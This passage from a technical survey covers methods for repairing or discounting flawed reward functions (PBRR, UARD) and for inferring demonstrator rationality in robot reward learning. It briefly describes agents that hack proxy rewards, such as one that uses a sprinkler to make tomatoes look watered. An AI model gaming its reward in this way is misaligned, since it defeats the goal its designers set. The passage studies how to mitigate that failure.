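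People also found the method easier. In the grid-map study, participants gave it an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for writing one reward for all the maps. They all wrote the separate rewards first, so they had more practice by the time they wrote the single one, which probably put the method at a slight disadvantage.

The advantage of designing separate rewards depends on how the problem is divided. Ratner and colleagues varied how many of the five terrain types appeared on each map. Separate rewards tended to do better with three or four types per map, but the two methods were about equal with two or five. Two types are easy to trade off with either method, and a map with all five is as hard as the whole problem. When they varied the number of maps, separate rewards saved the most time with five. The time difference was not significant with three, seven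 or nine maps, although regret was still lower overall. Averaged over these follow-up studies, designing separate rewards took 26% less time and led to 44% less regret, smaller gains than in the main experiments.

### Repairing a proxy from preferences

IRD trusts the written reward in the environment where the designer tested it. That trust is misplaced if the proxy already fails there, as many of the hacked rewards in simulations do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method for this situation, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to it:

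repaired reward = proxy + g

Here g is a neural network that assigns a correction to each transition and starts at zero. Each round has four steps.

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person which trajectory is better in each pair, with one from each policy.
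4. Refit g to all the preferences so far.

The preference model is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. On its own, it leaves a choice open. When the person prefers a trajectory that the proxy ranked lower, g can either raise the preferred trajectory or lower the rejected one. PBRR favours lowering the rejected one, by adding two penalties to the usual loss:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (g² on pairs the proxy ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (g² on the preferred trajectory in the other pairs)

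A case with three actions shows why this helps.

| Action | Proxy | True reward | Proxy after lowering A | Proxy after raising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B (reference policy) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The proxy reward ranks action A highest, but the person prefers B, the reference policy's action. Lowering A's reward after this single comparison is enough to put C, the best action, first. Raising B's reward instead would leave the agent copying the reference policy. Such penalties suit proxies that overrate some bad behaviour, as in most known cases of reward hacking. They shrink as preferences accumulate, in case the proxy has other kinds of errors.

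The same example shows how repair can stop too early. Add an action D with a true reward of 20 and a proxy reward of 0. After the first correction, the agent takes C and the person prefers C to B. The proxy already ranks C above B, so it isn't corrected again and the agent never tries D. The researchers describe a similar case. A version with extra exploration has a proven bound on regret if the total reward is linear in known features, but they left this exploration out of their main experiments because it is intractable for complex rewards. For the version they ran, they prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. That proof assumes error-free preferences based on regret, but the experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

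PBRR was tested in four simulations where the proxy causes reward hacking: highway traffic, a pandemic response, insulin dosing, and a grid where an agent should water tomatoes but can reach a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction with the ordinary loss, and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than all of them except in traffic, where it matched learning from scratch. In a larger comparison with nine runs per method, no alternative was significantly better than PBRR at any point after the questions began.

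On the tomato grid, a reward function learned from scratch was still wrong after 1,800 preferences. It rewarded the agent for standing on a tomato, so the agent stayed on one instead of watering the rest. Marklund and colleagues analysed this confusion of means and ends.

PBRR used fewer preferences than its rivals, but one round still took 361 comparisons for the tomato or traffic task, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The comparisons reuse the same trajectories (38 per round for the tomato task), which would make them less work to answer, but all the answers came from a simulation. Performance on the tomato task held up when the answers were slightly noisier but fell when the noise doubled, which meant that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly 75% of the time.

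The proxy has to contain some information. When the researchers replaced it with a random network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid. Using a randomly initialised reference policy made little difference, probably because the comparison depends more on the contrast between the policies than on the quality of the reference policy. The repaired reward also isn't safe to optimise indefinitely. New policies trained on it for much longer than during the repair did as well or better in traffic and the pandemic, but eventually got worse at insulin dosing.

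PBRR corrects faults that appear during training, but it produces a single repaired reward without a posterior, so it does not flag terrain that the agent has never encountered. IRD with cautious planning guards against faults that could not have appeared during training.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (UARD for short) needs no further questions once it has several ratings of each reward. It shrinks the estimated value of an action when the estimates disagree:

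score = μ / (1 + λ(σ_m + σ_h)/2)

μ is the average of several estimates of the total reward that follows the action, and σ_m is their standard deviation. The grid experiments used five estimates, trained from different random starting points. σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that several human annotators give the action, and λ sets the strength of the discount. With λ = 2, an action with an average of 8 and a total spread of 4 scores 1.6, so it loses to an action with an average of 5 and no spread.

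This rule also depends on where the reward's zero point is set. The lava shortcut has an average of 0, so it scores 0 despite its spread of 16.3 and still beats the detour at −4. If both routes also earn 10 for reaching the target, the shortcut scores 10/17.3, or about 0.6, and the detour scores 6. The robot now takes the detour, although the difference between the routes' averages hasn't changed. When averages are negative, the rule makes an uncertain loss look smaller. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive averages.

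Its proof that learning converges also has a gap. The proof treats the discount as fixed, but σ_m is computed from the estimates and changes as they are learned.

The main tests use small grids with a real goal that gives a reward of 10 and a trap that gives an observed reward of 4 but counts as a loss under the true reward. An ablation removes parts of the method one at a time and measures the number of trap visits late in training.

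| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no uncertainty | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties measured, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount from annotators only | 9 |
| Discount from value estimates only | 4 |
| Discount from both | about 0 |

Measuring uncertainty had little effect until the agent used it to choose actions. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, the full method cut trap visits by 93.6% compared with a standard deep Q-network, from about 4,290 to 274. A separate comparison on a grid of the same size gives 141 visits for the baseline and 10 for UARD, a reduction of about 93%. The percentage reductions are therefore similar, although the counts are very different.

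Avoiding traps doesn't guarantee good performance on the task. With UARD, the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0 but remained negative. The paper also reports that the gap between observed and true return shrank by 95.9%, to 3.2. However, its average returns for UARD, 9.1 observed and −4.0 true, differ by 13.1, which would make the reduction about 83%.

On a simulated two-legged walker, UARD settled near a return of 110, while the baselines reached about 350. The paper treats a return of 110 as stable walking and the higher returns as exploitation. This is weaker evidence than the trap counts, because a higher return could also come from better walking.

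### Disagreement and error

UARD assumes that the proxy's average error is bounded by a function that rises with both kinds of uncertainty. If that holds, low disagreement means a small error. The experiments can't test this fairly because their simulated annotators were built to disagree at the traps, so human uncertainty was high exactly where the reward was wrong. One annotator gave stable, accurate ratings, another consistently rated the traps as moderately attractive, and a third rated them erratically.

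Real annotators might all make the same mistake. If all three had misjudged the traps in the same way, σ_h would have been zero there. The value estimates offer limited protection because they learn from the same reward. After enough visits to a trap, they can all converge on the same inflated value, and the discount disappears. The paper acknowledges that such estimates can agree on a wrong value, and it relies on the annotators to prevent this.

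The ablation does provide some evidence that disagreement among the value estimates is useful, since it cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4 even without the annotators' σ_h. But the drop may partly reflect a feedback loop, in which early disagreement steers the agent away from the trap, so the agent collects too little data there for the estimates to agree. That loop would keep the agent away from any unfamiliar reward, good or bad, much as worst-case planning keeps it away from gold. A more convincing test would give the annotators errors unrelated to their disagreements, then check whether σ_m and σ_h still predict the known gap between the proxy and the true reward.

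The spread of an IRD posterior has a clearer meaning, but it also measures missing evidence rather than error. If the kitchen robot has no feature for closeness to the person's body, even worst-case planning gives it no reason to keep the cup away from her, because none of the candidate rewards penalises a path that passes close to her.

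## Scoring whether any available objective explains the demonstrations

After five high arcs, the kitchen robot assigned over 99% probability to the person caring about the laptop, although she was keeping the cup away from her body. That calculation held the inverse temperature β at 1. Bobu and colleagues instead infer β from the demonstrations along with the weights, and they call the inferred β situational confidence. If β is low whatever the weights are, the person's behavior looks nearly random under every objective the robot can represent. Someone who guides a robot's arm by hand usually has a purpose, so a missing feature is a likelier explanation than randomness.

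*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) introduced the idea but applied it only to a person's pushes on the robot during a task. The 2020 paper extended it to full demonstrations.

### The joint posterior

Bobu and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula with costs instead of rewards, and they write θ for the cost weights:

P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·φ(ξ)) / Z(θ, β)

The learner keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every pair of weights and inverse temperature. After a demonstration ξ, Bayes' rule gives

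b′(θ, β) = P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(ξ | θ̄, β̄) b(θ̄, β̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs. These probabilities still add up to one, as they did when the posterior hid the missing feature. The difference is that some of the pairs now have β at or near 0, where every trajectory is about equally likely whatever the weights. Such pairs are a concrete version of the "none of the above" hypothesis that Gelman and Shalizi discuss, and they gain probability when all the weights predict badly.

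Suppose the kitchen robot allows β to be 0, 1 or 5, with equal prior probability. After the five arcs, the laptop hypothesis has a probability of 55% and β = 0 has a probability of 90%. After ten arcs, these probabilities are 51% and 98%. Inferring β therefore lets additional arcs move the robot back toward even odds, whereas they made it more confident in its mistake when β was fixed at 1.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods need the designer to specify β, and leaves inferring it to future work. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that when a simulated person in a grid world was very noisy, assuming β = 1 led to much worse inference than fitting β. Setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high. If a person's choice falls short of the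 best one by δ in true reward, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βδ). A high assumed β therefore makes an ordinary mistake look like strong evidence against the true reward.

Ghosal and colleagues treat β as a property of the person. They measure it in a separate session by telling the person which reward to pursue and finding the β that best fits the response. Such a session would also help to interpret situational confidence. If someone scores high on known objectives but low on the real task, with the same features and comparison trajectories, clumsiness is a poor explanation for the drop. Fixed recordings rarely include such a session, and without one, a low β could mean either that no available objective fits or that the demonstrator model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't separate these two causes.

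### Why the weights need a fixed length

The formula depends only on the product of β and θ, so θ = (1, 0) with β = 5 gives the same probabilities as θ = (5, 0) with β = 1. Without a restriction on θ, any positive β would fit the same data equally well. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of unit length, whose squared weights add up to one. This is equivalent to letting θ have any length and calling that length β.

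Capping the length of θ would not be enough, because a short θ with a high β would still be indistinguishable from a longer θ with a lower β. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which learns rewards from people's preferences, uses such a cap. It allows any weights of length at most one, which is a reasonable way to bound a reward.

Giving the weights unit length also doesn't fix the units of the features. If the designer records distance from the table in centimetres instead of metres, the feature becomes 100 times larger, and the β that describes the same behaviour under the table hypothesis becomes 100 times smaller, while the β for the laptop hypothesis doesn't change. A β of 3 in one kitchen therefore can't be compared with a β of 3 in another unless the features have the same scale. Bobu and colleagues say that only the relative size of β matters for spotting misspecification, and suggest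 using a few simulated demonstrations to choose the threshold below which β counts as low.

### Three trajectories and two objectives

In a small made-up example, the person can choose among three trajectories with cost features A = (0, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0.6, 0.6). The robot considers two sets of weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three values of β. Under θ = (1, 0), the costs of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.6, which gives these probabilities:

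| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.6% | 5% |

Under θ = (0, 1), A and B swap places. All six pairs of θ and β start with the same probability, so the posterior after one demonstration is the table's column for that demonstration, rescaled to sum to 1.

| Demonstration | Weights | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
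| A | (1, 0) | 14% | 22% | 41% | 77% |
| A | (0, 1) | 14% | 8% | 0.3% | 23% |
| C | (1, 0) | 25% | 21% | 4% | 50% |
| C | (0, 1) | 25% | 21% | 4% | 50% |

After the person demonstrates A, the robot assigns θ = (1, 0) a probability of 77%, and the best single explanation is that the person follows this objective closely. A robot that fixed β at 5 would assign it 99%. Inferring β makes the robot slower to learn from a good demonstration, because a person acting at random might also have produced it.

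Demonstrating C leaves the two objectives level and favours low β. C costs 0.6 under either objective, slightly more than the average of the three trajectories (0.53), so choosing at random explains it better than either objective does. Repeating C strengthens that conclusion without ever separating the objectives:

| Times C is shown | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
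| 2 | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

We can rule out β = 5 almost immediately, but β = 1 remains plausible for a long time because it gives C a probability of 29%, close to the 33% of random choice. One odd demonstration can therefore be enough to rule out a demonstrator who follows either objective closely, but it takes many to rule out one who follows it loosely.

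No other non-negative weights would make C the best choice, because its cost is 0.6 times the sum of the two weights, and the lower of A's and B's costs is at most half that sum. If the person chose C on purpose, she probably wanted something that neither feature measures.

### The offline algorithm

For real demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues approximate the joint posterior in four steps.

1. Let each of the three weights be 0, 0.5 or 1, drop the case where all are 0, and rescale the rest to unit length. This leaves 19 different weight vectors.
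2. Take nine values of β: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
3. Draw random weights of unit length and compute a good path for each with a trajectory optimiser, until there are 1,500 comparison trajectories.
4. Give all 171 pairs of θ and β equal probability. For each demonstration, multiply the probability of each pair by the fraction below, then rescale.

exp(−β θ·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β θ·φ(ξ̄))

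The sum runs over the 1,500 comparison trajectories. It depends on the pair but not on the demonstration, so the 171 sums need computing only once. This works only if every demonstration has the same start, goal and surroundings. Demonstrations recorded in many kitchens would need a separate set of comparison trajectories for each kitchen.

Two simulated demonstrations, both produced by an optimiser, show the intended behaviour. When the path was optimal for staying close to the table, most of the probability went to the correct weights at the highest β. When the path was optimal for staying away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread almost evenly over the 19 weight vectors at the lowest β values. Both demonstrations were perfect for their own objectives, so human noise did not cause the difference. Results were more mixed when Bobu and colleagues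 tested the score on demonstrations from people.

The grid grows quickly with the number of features, from 19 weight vectors for three features to 58,025 for ten under the same scheme. For larger problems, Bobu and colleagues suggest sampling from the posterior or using only the most likely θ and β.

A different approximation avoids the comparison trajectories altogether. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, approximate Z from the shape of the cost around the best trajectory for each θ. For a complete demonstration, the most likely β is then

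β̂(θ) = Tk / (2 × [cost of the demonstration − cost of the best trajectory])

T is the number of time steps and k is the number of values in each action. For an arm with seven joints and 100 steps, an excess cost of 35 gives β̂ = 10, and an excess cost of 3,500 gives β̂ = 0.1. Situational confidence is roughly inversely proportional to the demonstration's excess cost per step. The formula needs one optimised path for each θ, and its accuracy is limited by the approximation to Z.

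Zurek and colleagues use it when a person steers a robot arm and the robot tries to guess the goal and help. In one test, the arm moved optimally towards a goal missing from the robot's list. The ordinary posterior soon put nearly all its probability on one of the two known goals, because that goal was less implausible than the other, but the inferred β stayed low for both.

### Four uses of the score

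Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should raise a flag and stop to ask for clarification when, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε. With ε = 0.5 in the three-trajectory example, one demonstration of C raises the flag. Demonstrating A does not, because β = 5 is the most probable value under θ = (1, 0). In response to such a flag, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) switches to learning a new feature, and Zurek and colleagues ask for a few demonstrations of the new task.

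With a fixed dataset, nobody can answer the robot's questions, but the analyst can still learn from the flag that the features need improving. The flag should be reported with the whole distribution over β, because it is the same after one demonstration of C, when β = 0 has a probability of 50% and β = 1 has 43%, as after twenty, when the probabilities are 95% and 5%.

A robot in the middle of a task can ignore a push that it can't explain and carry on with its plan. In a fixed dataset, discarding unexplained demonstrations can remove the evidence of a missing feature. Suppose a recording contains A seven times and C three times. The ten demonstrations give θ = (1, 0) with β = 1 a probability of 70%. If the analyst checks them one at a time and drops each C, the remaining seven give θ = (1, 0) with β = 5 a probability of 98%. The dataset now looks fully explained, although the person ignored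 that objective in three of the ten original demonstrations. Setting the flagged demonstrations aside for inspection would be safer than deleting them.

The robot can *average over β* by summing the probability of each θ over all values of β, then minimise the expected cost under the resulting distribution. If all the probability is on β = 0, the data are equally likely under every θ, so the posterior over θ equals the prior. If one θ explains the data perfectly and the others don't, that θ dominates the posterior. This use suits fixed data best because it requires no further human input and no decision about which demonstrations to keep.

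A robot that falls back on the prior can still fail to do what the person wants, so the prior has to be a sensible basis for action on its own. After any number of demonstrations of C, the two objectives are still equally likely, so the expected cost is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. The robot will choose A or B and never C, the trajectory that the person kept showing it.

The robot can instead minimise the expected value of β times the cost. Bobu and colleagues say this prioritises the parts of the task the robot is most certain about. After one demonstration of A, θ = (1, 0) gets about 23 times as much weight in the plan as θ = (0, 1), compared with 3.4 times under plain averaging.

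When nothing explains the data, this rule can undo the benefit of inferring β. In the kitchen, five high arcs put 90% of the probability on β = 0, and averaging gave the laptop hypothesis 55%. Multiplying by β removes every pair with β = 0. Almost all the remaining probability is on β = 1, where the laptop hypothesis leads by 148 to 1, as it did when β was fixed at 1, so the robot again steers around the laptop. With fixed data, it would be wise to use this rule only after checking that some θ has a high β.

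### How the comparison trajectories change the score

A demonstration looks good or bad only in comparison with other trajectories. The effect is easy to see in the three-trajectory example by changing the set after the person has shown C five times:

| Comparison set | Probability of θ = (1, 0) | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50% | 68% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| B and C | 95% | 9% | 12% | 79% |
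| A, B, C and five costly paths with features (2, 2) | 50% | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% |

If the set leaves out A, C is the best available trajectory under θ = (1, 0), and the robot becomes confident in an objective the person was not following. If it includes five terrible paths, C is better than average, and β = 1 explains it better than random choice does. In both cases, a flag with ε = 0.5 would no longer be raised.

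This makes step 3 of the algorithm important. Each of the 1,500 trajectories is close to the best for some weights, so the set contains few absurd paths that would make a poor demonstration look good. Bobu and colleagues say that the method works well in practice but has no theoretical justification, and propose importance sampling as a possible replacement. The fraction in step 4 is also a weak point because the demonstration need not be in the comparison set. If the demonstration beats every sampled path under some θ, the fraction can exceed 1 and keep growing with β. Adding the demonstration to the set prevents this.

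Near-duplicates in the set also change these probabilities. If the set contains ten almost identical versions of A, a perfect demonstration of A raises the probability of θ = (1, 0) to only 63% instead of 77%, and that of β = 5 to 24% instead of 41%. The Boltzmann formula counts each version as a separate option, so even a careful person has a small chance of picking this particular one. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues argue in *LESS is More* (2020) that people don't choose this way. In their online study, 47.5% of participants took the left-hand path when there was one good path on each side of an obstacle. With two more good paths on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that only 23% will go left, but 41% did. Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponential by the density of trajectories with similar features, and predicts that 47.5% will go left.

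They also used demonstrations from 12 people on a real robot arm to measure how much the choice of comparison trajectories changes the result. For each demonstration, they computed the posterior over the weights with ten different random sets of trajectories and measured how much the ten posteriors disagreed. In the task of avoiding a laptop, the standard model was less consistent than LESS with sets of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When they combined all 12 demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent than LESS when the sets were smallest. Repeated draws of 1,500 trajectories would therefore probably agree on a simple three-feature task. However, they could agree even if the optimiser that generates the trajectories biased every draw in the same way.

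Even a perfect sample of possible paths may differ from the options the person had, for instance when she can't push the arm low enough for the low path. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated such mismatches in four grid worlds. When the person had the best option but the robot's set omitted some of her others, the robot tended to be overconfident. When the robot's set contained all of her options plus extra ones, it tended to be underconfident. The worst results came when each set had options that the other lacked and the person didn't have the best option. Regret in that condition could be ten times the largest regret in the most similar conditions, and in the extreme case the robot learned the opposite of the true reward.

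### How the grids change the score

The list of β values acts as a prior. Equal probability on the nine values used by Bobu and colleagues makes β between 0.01 and 0.1 about as likely as β between 10 and 100. For the five high arcs in the kitchen, switching from the grid of 0, 1 and 5 to these nine values raises the laptop hypothesis from 55% to 61% under plain averaging. When the costs are weighted by β, its share of the total weight falls from 99% to 80%. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with another grid before relying on either result.

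A perfect demonstration ends up at the highest β on the grid, so a peak at 100 only means "at least 100". At the low end, β = 0.01 is close to random only if the differences in cost between paths are small. Features add up over a whole path, and if two paths differ in cost by 1,000, β = 0.01 makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely. No value on the grid would then represent a random person, and averaging over β would no longer protect the prior. Adding β = 0 to the grid avoids this problem and has no downside.

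A coarse grid of weights can make the features look insufficient when they are not. Suppose C had features (0.4, 0.4), which would make it the best of the three trajectories for someone who cares equally about both features. With only the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) available, ten demonstrations of C leave β split almost evenly between 0 and 1. If equal weighting is added to the list, it gets a probability of 95%, mostly at β = 5. The 19 vectors that Bobu and colleagues use make this error less likely for three features, but all their weights are non-negative, so a person who wanted the cup close to the laptop would look random to their robot even though it has a laptop feature.

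### A separate β for each feature

A single β describes how well the weights explain the whole demonstration, so it can't tell an analyst which feature the person neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

Here θ holds reward weights, so the minus sign is gone. A person might keep the cup upright very carefully (a high β for that feature) while paying little attention to the laptop (a low β), even though both matter to her.

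The extra detail brings back the problem that fixing θ to unit length solved. The data determine only the product βᵢθᵢ for each feature, and fixing the length of θ removes just one of these ambiguities. If the product for the laptop is near zero, the person may not care about the laptop, or she may care and have failed to show it. Merker and colleagues prove that when βᵢ is 0, every value of θᵢ gives the same likelihood.

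This method looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. People tend to hold a feature steady when they are attending to it, so a large variance suggests the person neglected it. The method calibrates what counts as large for each feature using simulated paths from policies that either pursue or ignore that feature. A language model helps exclude features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to attend to those features in new demonstrations.

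An analyst with a fixed recording can do every step except the last, which requires an answer from the person. The variances may show that the cup passed the laptop at many distances, but not whether she minded. The method also chooses from a list of known features, so it can't identify a feature the robot has never had.

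## Tests of the score with human demonstrations and corrections

Bobu and colleagues tested situational confidence in three studies. In one, people demonstrated a whole task, and the researchers examined what the robot would infer from the recordings. In the other two, people pushed the robot while it worked. The researchers measured how the score affects learning in the second of these.

### The demonstration study

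After practising, twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers told them what to prioritise. The robot always had its usual three features, for speed, the table and the laptop, so whether a feature was missing depended only on the instruction, and the researchers knew the answer for every recording.

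The researchers ran the offline algorithm, which infers the weights and β together, on single demonstrations and then on all 12.

| Instruction | Feature known? | From one demonstration | From all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Usually the right weights with a high β | The right weights with β about 1 |
| Avoid your own body | No | Low β for all weights | Even more probability on the lowest β |
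| Avoid your own body, from a different starting position | No | Either a high β for the laptop weights or a low β for all weights | Low β, but slightly higher for the laptop weights |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Several weightings, with no clear peak | The right weights with a fairly high β |

The score worked as intended in the first two scenarios. When the robot's model included the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. In the paper's highlighted example, the most probable β was about 100, the highest value on the grid. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the most probable β to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. Pooling also concentrated more probability at the peak, so the estimate of the objective became more certain even though the estimated accuracy of the demonstrations fell.

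A few bad demonstrations can dominate a pooled β. In Zurek and colleagues' approximation, β is inversely proportional to a demonstration's excess cost, so the pooled value is the harmonic mean of the individual ones. Ten demonstrations with a β of 100 and two with a β of 0.17 would give a pooled β of about 1, the same as twelve demonstrations with a β of 1 each. An analyst with a fixed dataset should therefore look at the individual scores too.

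### When avoiding the body also means avoiding the laptop

In the third scenario, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but the starting position was different, and some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop. A single such path gave a high β to the weights that count only distance from the laptop, so the robot assigned high confidence to an objective the person wasn't following.

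This failure is worse than the one in the made-up kitchen example, where the high arcs fitted the laptop hypothesis badly. Here the fit was good, so there would have been no low-confidence flag. If all 12 people had taken such paths, pooling them would have strengthened the mistake. But the other people took the shortest route that avoided the body, whether or not it passed close to the laptop. Their paths gave low confidence in every objective, which kept confidence low when the researchers pooled all 12.

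Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with high confidence in the laptop weights has at least found a way to do the original task using another feature. But this works only while the two features are correlated. If someone moves the laptop, avoiding it might bring the cup closer to the person.

The recordings from the first and third scenarios are also hard to tell apart by their scores, because both sets mix demonstrations that the laptop feature explains well with demonstrations that it doesn't. The poor fits came from imprecise demonstrations in the first set and from a missing feature in the third. The pooled confidence was lower in the third set, but an analyst with only that set would have nothing to compare it with. Looking at the unexplained paths would help. If they all make a similar detour, they probably share a purpose that the robot's features don't measure.

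### When people demonstrate a known feature poorly

The fourth scenario produced the opposite error. Because the table feature is summed over the whole path, the best path drops to the table at once and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cup starts 50 cm above the table and the path has 11 recorded points. If the cup reaches the table in two steps, its distances from the table add up to 75 cm. If it descends evenly, they add up to 275 cm, nearly four times as much. The robot treats the difference as noise, although the person may have done exactly what they intended.

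The posterior from the highlighted demonstration favoured several weightings that put a lot of weight on the table, but it did not clearly identify the right one. An analyst with only this demonstration might wrongly conclude that a feature was missing. All 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights.

Bobu and colleagues attribute this improvement to extra data resolving the noise in people's demonstrations. However, most participants lowered the cup gradually, and pooling can't average out a habit that people share. Pooling concentrates the posterior on the weights that best fit the habit, which in this case were the right ones. The robot's speed feature also favours gentle movements, so in another kitchen a mixture of the table and speed features might fit the same habit better, and pooling would then concentrate the posterior on the wrong weights.

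The four scenarios are useful illustrations, but they can't show how often each outcome occurs. The paper presents the posteriors as heat maps, without a statistical test. The robot never planned a path from these posteriors, so the study examined its beliefs but not its later behaviour. The measured improvement in behaviour comes from the experiments with corrections.

### Estimating confidence from a push

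A person corrects the robot by pushing its arm while it carries out its own plan, so there is too little time to compute the joint posterior over the weights and β. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β first, without using the weights.

They start by bending the robot's planned path in the direction of the push, to approximate the path that the person wanted. They then assume that the person first decided what feature values this path should have and then chose a push to produce them. All pushes that produce the same feature values have the same cost θ·φ, so this cost cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only the person's effort remains. The probability of the push is then approximately proportional to

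β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, expressed as a torque on each joint, and ‖u‖² is its squared size. The smallest push that would have produced the same feature values is u\*, which the robot finds with a numerical optimiser. The number of torques is k, and λ sets the cost of effort. The most likely β is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The estimate is high if the person changed the features that the robot knows about with little wasted effort. If much of the push did not change those features, the person probably cared about something else.

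For example, suppose the robot knows only about distance from the table. To keep the numbers simple, treat the push as having a downward part and a sideways part, and assume that only the downward part changes this distance. With k = 7 and λ = 1, the estimates are:

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 0.5 sideways | 9.25 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 down, 4 sideways | 25 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 6 down, 8 sideways | 100 | 36 | 0.05 |

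The last two pushes have the same direction, but the harder one gets a quarter of the gentler one's score. A person who pushes hard may therefore get lower scores than someone who wants the same thing but pushes gently. Changing λ also rescales every score, so the robot needs examples to learn which scores count as low.

### Reducing the update

An ordinary robot that learns from corrections changes its weights after every push:

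new θ = old θ − α(φ_pushed − φ_planned)

The step size is α, and the brackets contain the change in the path's features. If the push brings the path closer to the table, the distance feature falls and its cost weight rises. Bobu and colleagues multiply this change by p, the probability that the robot's features explain the push:

new θ = old θ − α × p × (φ_pushed − φ_planned)

If α is 0.1 and the push reduces the distance feature by 2, the weight rises by 0.2 when p is 1, by 0.02 when p is 0.1, and not at all when p is 0.

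The robot finds p by comparing two explanations. In one, the person was trying to lower a cost the robot can represent. In the other, the changes in the known features are random noise around the planned path. The estimate β̂ determines the prior probability of each explanation, and the observed feature changes then update those probabilities.

This calculation requires two sets of example pushes, one where the relevant feature is known and one where it is missing. It also requires a setting for the spread of the random feature changes. If that setting is much too high or too low, p goes to 1 and the robot learns from every push as before. Bobu and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the setting, and say that a poor choice can profoundly affect the method.

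### Can the estimate detect a missing feature?

Another 12 people each pushed the arm while it followed a fixed path without learning. The researchers asked them to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves, or its angle. The researchers then recomputed β̂ with different subsets of features. The same push could count as explained with one subset and unexplained with another, so differences in skill between people probably don't explain the result.

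The estimate was significantly higher when the robot knew about the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The 521 reflects how much data the test used. With only 12 participants, most of that data must come from reusing the same pushes with different features, so the test gives less evidence about differences between people than readers might infer from that number.

Estimates for unexplained pushes were close to zero. Those for explained pushes were higher on average but varied widely, because some people corrected the robot more efficiently than others. A high estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that the robot's model includes the relevant feature, while a low one could mean either that the feature is missing or that the push was clumsy. The test compared averages, so it didn't measure how often a threshold would misclassify a single push.

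Unexplained pushes also changed the features the robot did know about, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something false from them.

### The effect on learning

Bobu and colleagues measured this effect in a user study with 12 participants, none of whom had used the arm before. Each person corrected two versions of the robot, one with a fixed β that treated every push as reliable and one that used the reduced update. The order was random, and participants didn't know how either version worked.

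In two of the four tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Before each task, participants saw the faulty path and the path they should teach the robot.

The researchers' main measure was the difference between the features of the robot's actual path and those of the path it should have learned. They called this regret, although the term usually means lost reward. They also measured how far the weights moved in total, since weights that keep going back and forth suggest inconsistent learning.

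| Measure | Feature unknown | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the reduced update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights | Lower with the reduced update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

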